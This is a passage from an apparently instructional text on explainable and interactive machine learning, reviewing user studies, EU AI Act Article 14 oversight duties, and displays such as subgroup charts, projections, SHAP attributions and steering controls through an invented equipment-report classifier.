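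A designer who accepts that some explanation is useful must decide what to leave out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's *soundness*, meaning that everything in it is true of the system, from its *completeness*, meaning that it covers the whole system. Their music recommender searched 200,000 listeners for people whose tastes resembled the participant's, took artists from those listeners' collections, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper, and after each song they told a researcher why they thought the program had chosen it.

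The researchers tried four combinations of soundness and completeness. People given highly sound and highly complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding. Those given sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst. Most of those given a medium amount of each also scored low, although the researchers had expected this to be the best compromise. The least sound version replaced the 100 trees with a single test on one feature. People given this version with complete information understood the system fairly well and thought the explanations were worth their effort, but they gave the three lowest ratings for trust. One of them could not see why loudness kept coming up.

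Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. Only two participants mentioned the program's stated certainty about each song.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that if users will not read a full explanation, the designer should simplify the parts before leaving any out. Each group had four or five people, so this is only a suggestion to test, but it fits the safety office. A display of the three most influential words in each harbour report would be perfectly sound, but it would leave out that the classifier ignores tick-boxes, which is what the officer most needs to know.

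The last experiment connected understanding with correction. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a naive Bayes classifier like the one in the gate example, to sort messages into hockey and baseball folders. It began with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The 77 participants had little or no programming experience and 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Of these, 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words and folder sizes had led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change their importance.

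| Average result | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how many of the items a classifier picks out are right with how many of the right items it finds. The third row describes the classifiers that people worked with, where the explanations and word controls helped. For the bottom row, the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages that each person had labelled. The classifiers of people who could only label then scored higher, because those people had produced almost four times as many labels, but they never scored higher when compared after equal numbers of actions.

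So the better method depends on how long each label takes. People can tell a hockey message from a baseball message in seconds. At three minutes per report, an officer at the safety office would need nearly seven hours for the 135 extra labels, so changing the importance of a few words looks much more attractive there.

It is less certain that understanding caused the improvement. The 40 people had both explanations and extra controls, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Those who understood the classifier better tended to end up with a better one, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The comparison of understanding is also flawed. During the test, the explanation group had a sheet of important words similar to the one in the program, so part of their higher score may come from reading the sheet. They averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on the influence of folder size, although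 the program had shown it in a bar chart with every prediction. Folder size plays the same part in EluciDebug as the starting odds of 1/3 do in the safety office, so the officer could easily miss those odds too.

### A prediction test

The questionnaire from the 2015 experiment is a good model for a test that any office could run. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that the software had been trained on nothing else. They said which topic the software would choose for each of twelve new messages, and why. The researchers marked only the reasons, since a guess between two topics is often right by luck. Participants did well with or without explanations from the software when an obvious word, such as the name of the sport, decided the topic. The two groups differed mostly on messages where the deciding word had no natural connection with the topic and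 just happened to occur in the training messages. The group with explanations averaged 6.8 points out of 8 on these messages, and the group without averaged 2.8.

An office could adapt this into a test with three parts. In each part, the officer writes down a prediction before seeing the answer.

1. *An output.* The officer receives 20 reports without their probabilities, half of them above the reading threshold and half below, and says on which side each one lies and why.
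2. *A failure.* The officer writes a new report that describes a real equipment failure but that the classifier should put below the threshold. Then the officer looks at several batches of reports that colleagues have already checked, such as long descriptions, tick-box forms and translations, and says in which batch the classifier misses the largest share of failures.
3. *The effect of a correction.* On a copy of the model, the officer is about to mark the forced gate as a failure. For ten other reports, including the filing cabinet, the officer says whether the probability will rise, fall or hardly move.

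The first part should include some reports that the classifier gets wrong, such as a broken brake reported on a tick-box form. If the classifier is right about all 20 reports, an officer who can recognise equipment failures will get full marks without knowing anything about the classifier. Somebody who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark.

The officer should also note how confident they are in each prediction, as in the 2012 experiment, because a confident mistake is more dangerous than an admitted guess. The mistakes show what to fix. An officer who cannot predict outputs probably needs a better explanation of what information the classifier uses, and one who cannot predict failures needs to see more examples of them. If nobody in the office can predict what a correction will do, the program should show its effects before applying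 it. The office should repeat the test when the model or the reporting form changes. An officer who passes may still accept a wrong score when busy, since over-reliance has causes other than ignorance.

### What changes with language models

None of the three experiments used a language model, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to one. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), a preprint about dialogue agents that help people complete a task, noted that little research had examined the mental models users form of such systems. It agreed with the earlier work that these mental models affect whether the interaction succeeds, but it proposed that designers could have the agent adjust to users' different expectations instead of teaching every user the same thing.

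This works for only some expectations. If officers assume that a system takes tick-boxes into account, the best solution may well be to make it do so. But no change to how the system answers will justify the assumption that it never misses a broken hoist.

A language model also makes soundness harder to judge. EluciDebug's word sizes came directly from the calculation that produced its predictions. A language model can write a fluent reason for calling a report harmless, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. The model may also give different answers for the same report. Completeness matters at least as much as before, because an officer could easily assume that a system that writes knowledgeably about hoists has checked the service history of the hoist in the report, even if it hasn't.

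The prediction test still works, since it needs only inputs and outputs, but the office should run each report through the system several times and use the officer's reasons only to find out what the officer believes. Corrections become easier to write, but their effects are no easier to predict. An officer can write "count a gate that staff force open as a failure", but only a trial on other reports will show whether the system now also counts filing cabinets that staff force open.

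### Hiding the algorithm or explaining it

One school of design would greatly reduce how much the user must understand. Endert and colleagues, whose slogan is "the human is the loop", want the system to infer its settings from people's usual actions. Kulesza's group takes the opposing view that people can correct a system efficiently only if it explains its predictions and lets them change the explanation.

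The 2015 experiment contains evidence for both. Labelling is a familiar action that needs no knowledge of the algorithm, and it produced the best classifiers when there were enough labels and all the words were used. The word controls may even have distracted people, since three of the 40 who had them never labelled a message. But several people who could only label complained that they did not know what the program based its predictions on. Explanations also have little appeal when users can't act on them. In an earlier study cited by Kulesza and colleagues, people without direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any kind of explanation.

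Hiding the algorithm is better when users can see at once whether the result is right, can easily undo it, and can supply many examples with little effort. A colleague arranging 50 reports into piles for a meeting can drag them around and ignore the calculations, because a report in the wrong pile is easy to spot. Staff who label reports all day can also ignore the calculations, provided that somebody else checks what the model learns from their labels.

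That person needs an explanation. So does anyone who sets a threshold or decides whether a model is fit for use, because the errors that matter to them are in reports that nobody reads. Explanation is also worth providing when labels are scarce or when the user wants one specific change, such as adding forced gates but not filing cabinets. In the safety office, the person who needs an explanation is the officer in charge, whose mistakes would affect all 10,000 reports.

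A single interface can combine the two approaches. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) describes BrainCel, a prototype that puts machine learning inside an ordinary spreadsheet and adds several linked views that explain the model as the user builds it. Whichever approach a designer prefers, the interface should always show what data the system is using and what the user's last action changed. Without this information, people cannot notice that the system has misinterpreted a familiar gesture.

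### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some systems the designer will not be free to choose. The EU AI Act, a regulation of 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

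- understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
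- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require an overseer to understand the algorithm. Its emphasis on limitations and unexpected performance is closer to requiring that the overseer can predict failures. It does not mention how a user's corrections affect the model. Being able to override one output is different from understanding that effect, since an officer can overrule the score of a single report without knowing how that will affect the rest.

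The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, notes that Article 26(2) requires the deployer to make sure overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

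Judging when oversight is good enough is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem and lists proper understanding of a system's capacities and limitations as one component of effective oversight. A prediction test would give an organisation some evidence of this understanding. Article 14 specifies no such test or pass mark, so a good result would not prove compliance.

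These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The Commission's page marks the passages that this regulation changed, and none are in Article 14, so the duties themselves have not changed. *Article 113 entry into force and application* gives the new dates. Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery.

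The invented safety office may never fall under Article 14, because a classifier that only sorts equipment reports for an officer to read is not obviously on the Annex III list. If the office began using the same scores to assess the workers who filed the reports, the system could count as an employment use, and the office would need legal advice before December 2027.

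## Displaying the data, the model and its uncertainty

To learn where a classifier fails, an officer has to look at what it did with real reports. Five kinds of display help, and users usually need them in this order. Performance by subgroup shows where the model fails. A projection shows what the failing cases have in common, and feature attributions show which features the model used in a single case. "What if" changes to the input test that explanation, and a comparison of models helps the user choose a replacement. All five can mislead, usually without any visible sign in the display.

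### Performance by subgroup

A subgroup view calculates a measure such as accuracy separately for each part of the data, for example each depot, month or reporting form. In the invented safety office, suppose the classifier counts any probability above 0.5 as a failure, and correctly classifies 95% of the 9,000 reports on the old form and 65% of the 1,000 on the new tick-box form. Its overall accuracy is (8,550 + 650) / 10,000 = 92%. An officer who sees only this figure has no reason to suspect a problem with the new form. If half of next year's reports come on the new form, overall accuracy will drop to 80%, and the officer may think the classifier has got worse when only the mix of forms has changed.

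Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 of the 1,000 new-form reports describe failures, and the classifier finds 80 of them, misses 320 and wrongly flags 30 harmless reports. Those 350 errors give the 65% accuracy. A program that called every report harmless would score 60%, only five points lower. The view should therefore show missed failures and false alarms separately, and count them at the office's own threshold. Officers read every report that scores above 0.022, so they most need to know how many failures in each group score below that.

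Small groups produce alarming figures by chance. If the classifier gets 13 of a night shift's 20 reports right, its accuracy on such reports could be anywhere from about 43% to 82% (a 95% interval). Splitting reports by 20 depots and 12 months gives 240 groups, and about 12 will fall outside their 95% range even if the classifier is equally good everywhere. Each bar needs the number of reports and an interval beside it, and a low bar is a reason to read more reports before concluding that the classifier does worse on that group.

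The calculation also requires correct answers, which the office has only for reports that somebody has read. Reading a random sample of 200 reports per form would be enough here, because it would place the new form's accuracy between about 58% and 71%, well below 95%.

Failures are harder to find when they affect a group that the data don't identify. If the database has no column for the type of form, a bar chart can't compare the types, and the failure stays hidden. Some tools look for such groups automatically. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes one called OoDAnalyzer, which detects items that the training data cover poorly and arranges them in a grid with other items, so that an expert can work out why they are unusual. Such a grid might have revealed the tick-box reports before anyone thought of comparing forms.

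### Projections

A *projection* is a flat map of data with many features, on which nearby points should be similar. To map a set of reports, the program first turns each one into a list of numbers, perhaps 3,000 word counts, and then places the reports on the screen so that the distances between them are preserved as well as possible. Methods differ in which distances they preserve best. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions in which the data vary most and drops the others. Another common method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point's closest neighbours close, but it shows longer distances less accurately.

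A projection helps people see whether the failing cases resemble each other. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a map of handwritten digits as a neural network represents them. After training, the digits form well-separated groups, and many of the misclassified ones lie among digits of another class. One is a 3 that looks very like a 5. An officer might likewise see most of the missed failures together at one edge of a projection, and find that they are all tick-box reports.

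A flat map cannot preserve every distance. Take four one-word reports: "brake", "chain", "gate" and "wasp". With one feature per word, each report has a 1 in its own column and 0 in the other three, so every pair is the same distance apart (√2, or about 1.41). Three of these points fit on a screen as the corners of an equilateral triangle. The only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, but its distance to each corner is only 58% of a side. If the four reports are instead placed at the corners of a square, with "brake" diagonally opposite "gate", those two are 41% farther apart than "brake" and "chain". A viewer would conclude that "brake" has more in common with "chain" than with "gate", although the two pairs are equally far apart in the data.

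Some data lie close to a plane and project well, but users can't tell from the map whether theirs do. Two reports may be close on the screen only because the method dropped the features that separate them, and similar reports may end up far apart. With t-SNE, the size of a cluster and the width of the gap between two clusters mean very little, and a different random start can produce a different map. An officer could easily mistake an isolated cluster of reports from one depot, whose staff all begin with the same stock phrase, for a new type of failure. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) surveyed 200 papers in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* and report that earlier research found a gap between what users of these methods need and what the methods provide, which limits how far anyone should trust conclusions drawn from the scatterplots.

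The simplest remedy is to let the officer select a point and see its ten nearest neighbours in the original data. If only three of them are among its ten nearest on the map, the map is unreliable there. The program can calculate the share of neighbours that match for every point and colour the map by it. The officer should also check whether a cluster still appears when the method or settings change, and read some of the reports in it before naming it.

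### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the features the model used. The LIME method runs the model on slightly altered versions of the item and fits a simple formula to the results. Saliency maps, which work only on neural networks, highlight the parts of an image or text that most influenced the prediction. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, applies a formula from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among a team. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order.

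Only two words matter in the report of the forced gate, "stuck" and "forced", so there are two possible orders. The starting odds are 1/3 (a probability of 0.25), and the two words multiply the odds by 2.6 and 1.25, as before.

| Order | Change from "stuck" | Change from "forced" |
|---|---|---|
| "Stuck" first | 0.250 → 0.464 (+0.214) | 0.464 → 0.520 (+0.056) |
| "Forced" first | 0.294 → 0.520 (+0.226) | 0.250 → 0.294 (+0.044) |
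| Average | +0.22 | +0.05 |

The contributions add up to the prediction (0.25 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.52). A bar chart of them would show the officer that "stuck" accounts for most of the difference between this report's prediction and the average one. Even ten words can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so programs use shortcuts or approximations to calculate the contributions.

The chart describes the model, so a long bar for "stuck" means that the word was more common in failures in the training data. It is not evidence that this gate is broken. The bars also depend on the starting point, so the same words would have had different contributions if failures had been more common in the training data. When two features carry the same information, the chart splits their contribution between them, and each looks less important than it is. A feature that the classifier never receives, such as a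 ticked box, has no bar.

### "What if" changes

In a "what if" display, the user edits an input and the program runs the model again. Deleting "forced" from the gate report lowers its probability from 0.52 to 0.46. The officer can also copy a tick-box report, tick "equipment damaged", and see that the probability doesn't change. In a few seconds, the officer learns that the classifier ignores the boxes, which no attribution chart would show. Like the prediction test, a "what if" display also works with a language model.

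Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 27 people, nearly all with a background in computer science, how visualisation could increase trust in machine learning. Most of them gave the top score to exploring "what if" scenarios, among other ideas. This is evidence that practitioners want displays for exploring such scenarios, but it doesn't show that the displays improve their decisions.

*MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026) combines "what if" changes with attributions in a web tool for chemists who want to know whether a molecule will pass through a cell membrane. The chemist draws a molecule, and the program describes it by 2,048 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether certain small groups of atoms are present. A set of decision trees turns these features into a probability of permeability. SHAP gives each feature a contribution, which the program divides equally among the atoms involved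 and then smooths into a coloured overlay on the drawing. Red regions favour permeability and blue ones count against it. The chemist can then change a blue region and submit the molecule again.

In their demonstration, the first prediction for a ring-shaped peptide is 42%. The overlay is blue around several nitrogen atoms in the ring that lack a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). Over several rounds, the user adds a methyl group to each of these nitrogens, and the prediction rises to 93.4%.

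Chemists already use this modification to improve permeability, so the suggestion is plausible. But 93.4% is the model's estimate for a molecule that exists only on the screen. The classifier labelled 79.8% of the test molecules correctly, and a user who keeps editing until the score goes up will tend to find changes that the model overrates as well as changes that help. An edited input may also be unlike anything in the training data. Users can address these problems by treating the result as a suggestion and testing it, the chemist with a laboratory measurement and the safety office by sending someone to look at the gate.

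The colours in MolExplain have a limitation too. The program rescales them for each prediction, so the darkest blue in one picture may represent a much smaller effect than the darkest blue in the next. Dhararag and Cashman state this and direct users to the probability for comparisons between versions, but a user who puts two overlays side by side could still easily misread them. A fixed colour scale would prevent this, though weak effects would then be harder to see.

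### Comparing models

To compare two models, a program runs both on the same cases, shows their measures side by side and lists the cases on which they disagree. Suppose the office trains a second classifier that also uses the tick-boxes. It is right about 94% of old-form reports and 85% of new-form ones, or 93.1% overall (all numbers are invented). Overall accuracy improves by 1.1 percentage points because the second classifier makes 200 fewer errors on the new form and 90 more on the old one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the 90 extra errors are. If they are broken hoists that the first classifier used to catch, the office might keep both classifiers, using the first for the old form and the second for the new one.

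In a test of only 200 reports, a difference of 1.1 points is about two reports, which could be due to chance. If the office tries 20 versions on the same test reports and keeps the best, part of the winning score is also luck. Similarly, one practitioner whom Chatzimparmpas and colleagues questioned worried that people who steer a model's training by looking at charts may "fish" for the results they want. The office should set aside some checked reports that it doesn't use to train or choose a version, and test the chosen version on them once at the end.

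### Tracing a pattern back to single records

A pattern in any of these displays is only a reason to look further, so the user needs a quick way to get from the pattern to the records behind it. Three techniques provide this. With *linked views*, selecting items in one display highlights them in all the others. *Filtering* hides items that don't meet a condition. *Details on demand* lets the user click an item to open its full record.

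Suppose the officer selects the bar for missed failures on the new form. The corresponding points are highlighted on the projection, and most of them form one cluster. The officer filters the list of reports to that cluster, sorts it by probability and opens the report with the lowest. It shows the original form, with "lifting equipment" and "damaged" ticked, beside the text that the classifier received, which is "see above". The officer now knows why the classifier failed, without needing an average or an attribution. The record has to show the original form as well as the processed text, because "see above" alone would not explain the failure.

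Yuan and colleagues describe LabelInspect, which applies the same idea to labels from crowdworkers. One linked view shows which categories people confuse, another shows the items and a third shows the workers, so an expert can trace a cluster of doubtful labels to a few unreliable people. But every extra view is one more thing to learn and watch. Squares, a tool that Liu and colleagues discuss, puts everything into one display for this reason. Each category starts as a simple stack that the user can expand until every item is a small box, with a solid fill if the classifier was right and stripes if it was wrong. For an officer who looks at the classifier once a week, one such display plus a list of reports may well be enough.

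### A cycle of understanding, diagnosis and refinement

Displays are worthwhile only if they lead to a better model or a better decision about using it. Liu and colleagues divided this work into understanding why a model behaves as it does, diagnosing why it performs badly, and refining it. In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) turned these tasks into a cycle and built a system around it.

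Their basic unit is the *explainer*, a module that takes in one or more versions of a model. It produces either an explanation, which the user needs to understand and diagnose the model, or a change that creates a new version. Explainers that take in two versions can compare them, and then the cycle starts again.

The system, also called explAIner, extends TensorBoard, a common tool for inspecting neural networks. For understanding, it shows the network as a diagram and explains each part the user clicks on. For diagnosis, it offers a toolbox of methods such as LIME and saliency maps, with a card beside each result explaining how to read it. For refinement, it recommends changes and gives reasons for them, but the developer has to make them. Users can save findings to a bar along the screen and later put them in a report. In one example, a network misreads a handwritten 7. Two attribution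 methods show that it is relying on the wrong parts of the image, and the system suggests adding a type of layer suited to images. The new network recognises the 7, and both methods now highlight the relevant strokes.

Spinner and colleagues tried the system with nine people: two novices, two who used models but had not built neural networks, and five developers. Each spent about an hour with a member of the team, thinking aloud while working on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with an interview before and after. All nine were very positive about the system's overall usefulness and liked being able to save findings. Many would have merged understanding with diagnosis, and half thought the system too complex for beginners. Several did not trust the explainers' results and wanted to know how the methods worked. Some doubted that a program could recommend good refinements at all.

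The study was a sensible way to find out what to improve, but it cannot show that the cycle leads to better models. There was no comparison group, a member of the design team sat beside every participant, and nobody measured whether the diagnoses were correct. The distrust is still interesting, because an explanation is also the output of an algorithm and can be wrong. The designers offered the cards as a remedy and proposed further displays to explain the explanation, but those could need explaining too, and so on indefinitely. An easier check is to make the change that the explanation suggests and see whether the model responds as expected.

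### How uncertainty builds up

Each of these displays is produced by a chain of steps, and each step can add errors. Sacha, Senaratne and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Uncertainty, Awareness, and Trust in Visual Analytics*, extended the knowledge generation model to include uncertainty, which starts at the data source and passes through the system, where each component can add more. People can sensibly decide how far to trust the result only if they are aware of its uncertainty. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (2022) adds that drawing the display also takes several steps, such as filtering the data and matching values to colours, and that the settings for each step contain assumptions.

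Suppose the office wants to use the 1,000 new-form reports to estimate how many equipment failures occurred. An officer reads a random 200 and finds 80 failures, which suggests 400 in all 1,000 reports, though sampling error alone means the number could be from about 335 to 469. Staff also don't report every failure. If they report between 70% and 90% of them (an invented range), the true number could be anywhere from 370 to 670. A chart based on the classifier would show only 110, which is the 80 failures the classifier found plus the 30 harmless reports it flagged. If the chart colours everything below 150 green, the depot will look safe.

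Errors can also cancel out, which can be worse than adding up. *Characterizing Uncertainty in the Visual Text Analysis Pipeline* (2022) warns that later steps may cancel earlier errors and so hide a problem. The classifier makes 450 errors on old-form reports. If half of these are missed failures and half are false alarms, the total on the chart will be right, and an officer who checks it against the repair records will be reassured. But the list of failures will still lack 225 reports that belong on it.

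The same paper points out that showing every source of error at every step would overwhelm the user, and suggests explanations that appear in place and on request. The safety office's chart could show a range beside the total, and a click could list the sources of that range, largest first. Fading uncertain values is another common technique, but a user may mistake a faint colour for a low number. Showing where uncertainty has spread also helps. Liu and colleagues describe MutualRanker, a tool for ranking social media posts, which showed an expert that the uncertainty in a "nationalparks" cluster's scores came from a neighbouring cluster about politics. The expert used his own knowledge to raise one hashtag's score, and the program updated the related scores.

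A display cannot show a range for something nobody has estimated. If the office has no estimate of what share of failures staff report, the accurate label is "reported failures", because "failures" alone would suggest that the chart counts all of them.

### Whether transparent models help people notice errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

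In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its multipliers either shown or hidden. Everyone in these groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. The fifth group had no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, with three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both were far too high.

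People who saw the two-feature model with its multipliers were best at predicting its output. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the multipliers stayed closer to the model's bad prediction than people who didn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the prediction, but the estimates of those who saw the multipliers were further from the actual price. People who had no model estimated the price of the two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people who had one, but were less accurate on the ordinary apartments.

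A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high produced nearly the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause. The researchers suspected that the multipliers took up people's attention and kept them from noticing the odd combination of rooms. The next two experiments support this explanation.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. Showing the multipliers no longer made people worse at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning in red above each unusual apartment, pointing out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's bad predictions. It also removed the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers, which remained for people who saw no warning.

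The evidence that transparency can backfire is strong for this task, because participants were randomly assigned to large groups and the effect appeared in three experiments. It is less clear how far the effect extends, because the participants were not estate agents, the model was one simple formula, and the errors all came from one kind of unusual case. The result matters for the safety office because an officer who predicts the classifier's scores well may still overlook a strange report.

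Based on their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's internals until they ask to see them. The warning has the best support, but it was tested under ideal conditions, appearing only where the model was wrong and identifying the exact problem. A real detector will miss some odd reports and flag many ordinary ones, and officers may learn to ignore it. Asking for estimates first has weaker support because it changed the procedure of the third experiment in several ways at once. None of the experiments tested hiding the internals until users ask for them.

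### How data scientists read interpretability tools

Experts might do better than the general public. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested two widely used tools with people who build models for a living. One was SHAP, applied to a model made of decision trees. The other was a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can see the whole model as a set of charts.

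The researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems they met in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the chart for age. Eleven data scientists each explored the data and the model with one of the two tools and a printed tutorial.

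| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| The same employer under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, which divides its importance | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

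The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above neutral. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score meant on any type of chart, and about half misunderstood it completely.

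GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. This favours the GAM, although each tool explained a different model, which may account for some of the difference. People who read the charts well and had used machine learning for longer were more reluctant to put the model to use.

The survey had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the charts were worse than no explanation at all. Participants also knew that no real customer depended on their answers. Still, the survey and the apartment experiments together give good reason not to assume that a display works because experts like it. In the earlier explAIner study, by contrast, several users distrusted the explainers. They could ask questions of a design team member sitting next to them, whereas most of Kaur's participants had only a tutorial. MolExplain shows that designers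 still rely on SHAP six years later, and its stated contributions do not include a test of whether chemists read the overlay correctly.

Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that let users ask follow-up questions and that encourage slow, careful reasoning, but they did not test any. Their results also suggest some simpler changes. Axis labels should state what the numbers mean, such as "percentage points added to the probability of a failure" rather than "SHAP value". Charts that people will compare need the same scale. A curve should have the number of records at each value plotted beneath it, because a tall column at 38 would have shown that something was wrong with the ages. The office can also check whether its officers are reading a chart carefully by showing them a copy with the labels swapped, as the researchers did, and seeing whether anyone objects.

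## Giving users ways to correct a model

An officer who finds where a classifier fails needs a way to change the classifier. *Steering* means changing an analysis or model through data, labels, parameters, goals or instructions. Most systems offer one or more of four steering controls. These differ in how precisely users can state what they want and how much they have to know.

| Control | What the user does | What the system recomputes | What the user must know |
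|---|---|---|---|
| Setting parameters | Changes a number, such as a threshold or the number of groups | The whole result | What the number does, and whether any value of it gives the result they want |
| Labelling examples | Marks reports as failures or harmless | The model, fitted to the larger set of training data | What belongs in the category |
| Editing features or rules | Adds, removes or reweights words, or rewrites a rule | Every result that depends on the word or rule | Which words indicate a failure, and where else they occur |
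| Semantic interaction | Moves reports together or apart on a map | The weights of the features, then the map | Which reports belong together and, afterwards, what the system inferred |

### Setting parameters

A parameter is the easiest control to build, but it may not let users express what they want. Endert and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 points in the shape of a flower, with 200 in each of four petals and 200 in the stalk. They divide the points with k-means, a common method that requires the user to set the number of groups. With four groups, each contains a petal and a quarter of the stalk. Even with five groups, one for each part of the flower, some of the stalk is still grouped with the petals. The user can see what is wrong but can only change the number of groups.

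Their alternative lets the user fill in a small table that relates the old groups to the new ones. Here, each of the four petals remains a group, and the stalk becomes a fifth group that takes points from all of them. The program then looks for five groups that fit the table, and it separates the stalk cleanly. The flower is an invented example, but the safety office could easily have the same problem. Suppose the officer lowers the reading threshold from 0.022 to 0.005 to catch the harbour depot's missed failures. This adds 2,500 reports to the reading list, but only 120 come from the harbour (invented numbers). The threshold applies to every depot, so the officer would spend 119 hours reading reports from depots that had no such problem.

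### Labelling examples

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which reports to label, usually those for which the current model's predictions are least certain. In *interactive labelling*, a person chooses them from a visual display.

In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, from the late 2010s, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues compared 16 people with 16 active-learning strategies on images of handwritten digits. The participants, who all had some expertise in visualisation, data mining or machine learning, saw the images as crosses on a projection and clicked on those they wanted to add to the training data. The program then revealed the digit and filled in the correct label, so this part of the experiment measured only how well people chose. After each label, the researchers retrained five standard classifiers and averaged their accuracy on other images.

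When the images showed only zeros and ones, 20 labels chosen by people gave an accuracy of 96%, compared with 85% for 20 labels chosen by algorithms. With all ten digits, the figures were 42% and 35%, both far below the 70% reached by a program that knew the correct labels and always picked the most useful image.

The algorithms did poorly at first because they relied on a model that had learned almost nothing, which is known as the cold start problem. In a longer run, they needed about 50 labels before they did better than choosing at random. People could look at the map and take an image from each cluster, and later they turned to the borders between clusters and to outliers. They liked displays that coloured each point by its predicted class or outlined each class.

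Bernard and colleagues conclude that interactive labelling can beat active learning if the projection separates the classes well. This would explain why people outperformed active learning most with two digits, which form clear clusters, and by much less with ten digits, which overlap. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they never varied the projection while keeping the task the same, and ten classes are also harder to learn than two.

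In a second part, participants had five minutes to label as many images of the ten digits as they could, this time entering the labels themselves. Those who could draw a loop around a cluster and label it all at once labelled about 450 images on average, far more than with any other method. But the images chosen by the algorithms produced more accurate classifiers. Many people labelled large numbers of nearly identical images and labelled no examples of some digits.

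Labelling a report in the safety office takes three minutes, so the first part of the experiment, which compared equal numbers of labels, is the better guide. The office has 800 labelled reports on the old form and almost none on the new one, which is a cold start. The officer could choose the first 50 new-form reports from a map and then let an algorithm suggest more. Before relying on the map, the officer should colour the already labelled reports by label. If failures and harmless reports are mixed throughout, the map offers little help, and random selection would be simpler.

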